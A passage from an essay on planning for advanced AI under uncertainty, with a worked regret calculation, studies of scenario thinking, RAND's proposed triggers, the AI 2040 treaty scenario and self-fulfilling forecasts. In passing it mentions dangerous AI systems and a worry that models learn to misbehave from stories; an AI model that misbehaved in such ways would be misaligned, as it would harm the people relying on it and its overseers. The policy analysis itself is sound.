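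Lempert and colleagues tried this on economic growth and the environment in the 21st century, and judged the results by four different sets of values. No fixed policy was robust, whether it made a slight effort or a crash effort. They did better with policies that set ten-year environmental targets and adjusted each year to meet them. The most promising one also limited the cost, which Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) call a "safety valve" in *Shaping the Future*. Finally, a group of RAND experts invented surprises that broke with current trends, and the team tested the policy against them.

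All these futures came from a modified version of a single computer model, just as every run of the *Limits to Growth* model used the same basic equations. Even a million runs can therefore leave out the future that happens. The share of runs in which a policy succeeds is also not the probability that it will succeed. If analysts add more runs with slow growth, a policy suited to slow growth will succeed in a larger share of them, even though slow growth has not become more likely.

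### A worked example

Suppose a government is deciding how to prepare for advanced AI, which may arrive in a few years or in several decades. Waiting would be disastrous if AI arrives soon, but introducing strict rules and a large inspectorate now would be wasteful if it takes decades. So officials design a third option, in which they recruit a small team of inspectors, draft the rules, and agree which events would bring the rules into force.

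The table lists an invented loss for each option in each future. An option's regret in a given future is its loss minus the smallest loss among all the options in that future.

| Option | Loss if fast | Loss if slow | Regret if fast | Regret if slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act fully now | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Build capacity, with agreed triggers | 27 | 4 | 7 | 4 | **7** |

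Building capacity has the smallest worst-case regret, even though it isn't the best option in either future. Officials can work this out without giving either future a probability.

They can also ask which probabilities would make each option best. If p is the chance of the fast future, the expected losses are:

- act fully now: 20p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 10p
- wait: 100p
- build capacity: 27p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 23p

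Building capacity is better than waiting when p, the probability of the fast future, is above 4/77, or about 5%, and better than acting fully when p is below 6/13, or about 46%. An official who gives the fast future a 10% chance and one who gives it a 40% chance should therefore choose the same policy, so they don't need to agree on the probability.

They do need to settle it if one of them is outside that range. Someone who puts the chance at 2% should prefer to wait, and someone who puts it at 70% should want to act fully now. But by their own estimates, the middle option adds little to either person's expected loss. It raises the loss from 2 to 4.5 for the person at 2%, and from 17 to 20.1 for the person at 70%. Waiting would raise the second person's expected loss to 70.

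### Where the losses come from

The result depends on the losses, which are often as uncertain as the probabilities. Each row below changes one number and keeps the others fixed.

| Change | Building capacity is best when the chance of the fast future is |
|---|---|
| None | 5% to 46% |
| Waiting loses 1,000 in the fast future | 0.4% to 46% |
| Acting fully loses 30 in the slow future | 5% to 79% |
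| Building capacity loses 40 in the fast future | 6% to 23% |

Making the disaster ten times worse strengthens the case against waiting, but it doesn't affect the choice between the other two options. That choice depends partly on the harm done by acting too early, which is easy to underestimate. Sarma and colleagues mention compliance costs that favour large companies over start-ups, and research that nobody does because the rules discourage it. Officials also have to decide how to weigh lives lost to a catastrophe against lives lost to delay, which is partly a moral question.

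The middle option works only if officials act on the triggers. Suppose that in the fast future there is a 10% chance that they ignore them and lose 100, as if they had waited. The expected loss from building capacity in that future rises from 27 to 34.3, and building capacity is best only up to about a 30% probability of the fast future. Its expected regret in the fast future also doubles to about 14, more than the 10 for acting fully now.

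Adding an option can also change how the existing options compare on regret. Suppose someone adds a crash programme with a loss of 15 in the fast future and 60 in the slow one. Hardly anyone would choose it, since it has the lowest expected loss only if the fast future is more than 91% likely. But it lowers the smallest loss in the fast future from 20 to 15, so the regret from building capacity there rises from 7 to 12. Acting fully, with a largest regret of 10, now looks better. An advocate could use this to change the recommendation by adding an option that she never expects anyone to take. The new option doesn't change the expected losses of the others, so it is worth calculating both expected loss and regret.

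### Whether scenarios improve judgement

Psychologists have found that scenarios can both distort people's judgement and correct it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning the 1976 US presidential election and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. People tended to think the result they had imagined was more likely, though imagining it had taught them nothing about the voters. A vivid scenario such as AI 2027 may therefore make the events it describes seem more likely to a reader even if its arguments don't persuade her.

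Considering several scenarios can make people less overconfident. Paul Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, found that people who had worked through scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities. This usually helps, because most people's ranges are too narrow, but someone whose ranges were already well calibrated would do worse by widening them.

Philip Tetlock reported a different problem in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). When experts considered rival scenarios for a country's future in detail, the probabilities they gave added up to more than 100%, although only one of the scenarios could happen. An expert might give three scenarios 50%, 40% and 30%, for example, because each seems plausible while she is thinking about it. The effect was stronger among open-minded experts, who were otherwise the better forecasters, perhaps because they could more easily imagine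 each scenario happening.

Planners can make experts' probabilities add up to 100% by having them divide that total among all the scenarios and "none of these". That won't help if the imagined scenarios still get too large a share. These studies also measured beliefs rather than decisions, and an organisation could have better beliefs and still make the same decisions, as most of Shell did in 1972.

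### RAND's triggers

Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI. They advise governments to treat forecasts as a way to organise scenarios, not as dates to plan around. They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different investment policy, because a bare 20% chance doesn't tell an official whether anything she does would alter it. (Large language models did the primary drafting of their report, while the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. This doesn't make the advice wrong, but it is a reason to check the details.)

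In their view, the timing of a response should depend on the kind of policy. Security measures should respond to what AI can do, even before a company releases it. Help for workers can wait for visible effects on jobs, but governments need to set up the systems to deliver it years earlier, because changing unemployment insurance or expanding retraining takes a long time.

They say planners should reconsider any assumption that advanced AI is far off if, for example, AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own or AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research.

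It is hard to say whether the first has happened. The Government Office for Science cites METR's estimate that the longest time horizon in February 2026 was 12 hours at 50% success. Two working weeks are about 80 hours, which would take 2.7 more doublings. If the time horizon doubles every 4 to 5.5 months, it would reach 80 hours between January and May 2027. But the top of METR's range for February was 66 hours, less than half a doubling short of two working weeks, and AI progress seems to have sped up since.

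AI may already have passed the second threshold at one company, Anthropic. METR's October assessment of the company measured the speed of progress, not the share of research that AI does. But Cotra roughly estimated that such a speedup required researchers to be about ten times as productive. If people still did half of the work at their old pace, output could at most double, so a tenfold increase would mean that AI had taken over much more than half. This conclusion depends on Cotra's estimate and applies only to Anthropic, while RAND's threshold is about AI research in general.

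Both triggers would be more useful if they specified a success rate, a test and who would decide whether AI had passed it. Even then, Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically because, they argue, thresholds are hard to define in advance and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to stay hard for years, and none of these events alone changed policy dramatically.

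That is a reasonable objection to automatic responses, but officials with full discretion can keep finding reasons to wait. As a compromise, the trigger could force a public decision by a fixed date without dictating what the decision will be. The trigger also has to come early enough to leave time to prepare. AI 2027 puts only five months between the superhuman programmer and the superhuman researcher, so a government that waited for the first before hiring inspectors would probably still be hiring them when the second arrived.

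### Testing a policy by writing the story

An official can also test a policy by describing in detail a plausible future in which it makes things better, a method Kokotajlo and Joshua Turner propose in the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025). At each step, the official asks what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting in their own interests. A country that had been racing to build AGI, for instance, would probably look for ways to break a treaty against it.

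This exposed a gap in the group's own plans. They wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before either had a superhuman coder, then realised that neither could check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology needed didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and also changed their current policy priorities.

A policy can fail such a test merely because of the story chosen. Kokotajlo and Turner argue that making AI companies legally liable for harm would do little in the world of AI 2027, where OpenBrain must choose between running a dangerous system and letting China overtake it. But they accept that liability could matter much more if the main danger were criminals misusing AI, since courts could still enforce the law. Passing the test doesn't show that a policy is good either, because a writer can usually find some future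 that suits it. Kokotajlo and Turner recognise that authors may become too attached to one scenario, and recommend policies that would work in many others. A reader objected that governments often act on pride or impulse, so a story in which every country pursues its interests may be unrealistic.

The group applied the method in AI 2040, its scenario of July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a proposal to slow AI development so that the world is ready for superintelligence. In the story, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries locate about 98.5% of existing AI chips, move them to data centres that both can inspect, and raise a shared limit on AI's abilities step by step. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as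 capable as the best human experts, and use that AI to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

AI 2040 explicitly assumes that America makes only good decisions, while other countries behave plausibly and cheat when it benefits them. The group estimates that if China secretly kept the missing 1.5% of chips, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The scenario therefore takes American support for the agreement as given and tests whether the agreement could work. One reader noticed that it leaves out a future in which the American government takes over the AI companies, which he considered politically likely.

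The agreement also has to last more than a decade, from the late 2020s to 2040. Alexander mentions the nuclear deal with Iran, which by his count lasted barely two years. In robust decision making, an analyst would look for the futures in which the AI agreement collapses after two or three years, and ask whether the countries would then be better or worse off than if they had never signed it. A plan that left behind trained inspectors and safer data centres would do better in those futures than one whose benefits all came at the end.

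### Forecasts that change what happens

AI 2040 is meant to influence events. Alexander hopes that people will compare politicians' plans with it, and that a government will have it ready when a crisis comes. AI 2027 may also have influenced events, although its stated aim was accuracy. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance.

A forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Moore's law became a target for the whole chip industry because companies expected to fall behind if they missed it. Sarma and colleagues recount that the American industry association used the trend as the baseline for its plans, and that Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast of AGI within a few years could also attract money and staff that bring it closer, and a story about a close race with China could persuade each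 side to go faster.

Some people also worry that AI systems will learn to misbehave from stories about misbehaving AI in their training data. Kokotajlo and three colleagues don't share this concern, and in July 2025 the AI Futures Project published their post *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*.

A warning can also prevent what it predicts, which makes it hard to choose a number to publish. Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance if nobody responds, and that for every two percentage points in the published forecast, governments take precautions that lower the chance by one point. A forecaster who publishes 40% brings the real chance down to 20%, so her forecast is now too high. The only forecast f that stays correct after publication satisfies

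f = 40% − f/2,

which gives about 27%.

Sometimes any single forecast becomes wrong once it is published, because people act on it. For example, governments might act only on a forecast of 30% or more, and their action might cut the chance of the event from 40% to 10%. Any forecast of 30% or more would then lower the chance to 10%, while any lower forecast would leave it at 40%. The forecaster can avoid this by publishing two probabilities, 40% if governments don't act and 10% if they do. The Government Office for Science does something similar by leaving any British policy response out of its scenarios, so that officials can add their own. But governments will either act or not, so nobody can directly check the forecast for the other case.

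People who issue warnings can easily excuse a wrong prediction by saying that the warning worked, as supporters of AI 2027 could if its events never happen. To make that claim testable, they could name in advance the decisions their warning would have to prompt, such as a company delaying a system or two governments agreeing to inspections. If the disaster doesn't happen and nobody has made any of those decisions, the warning can't have prevented it in the way they described.
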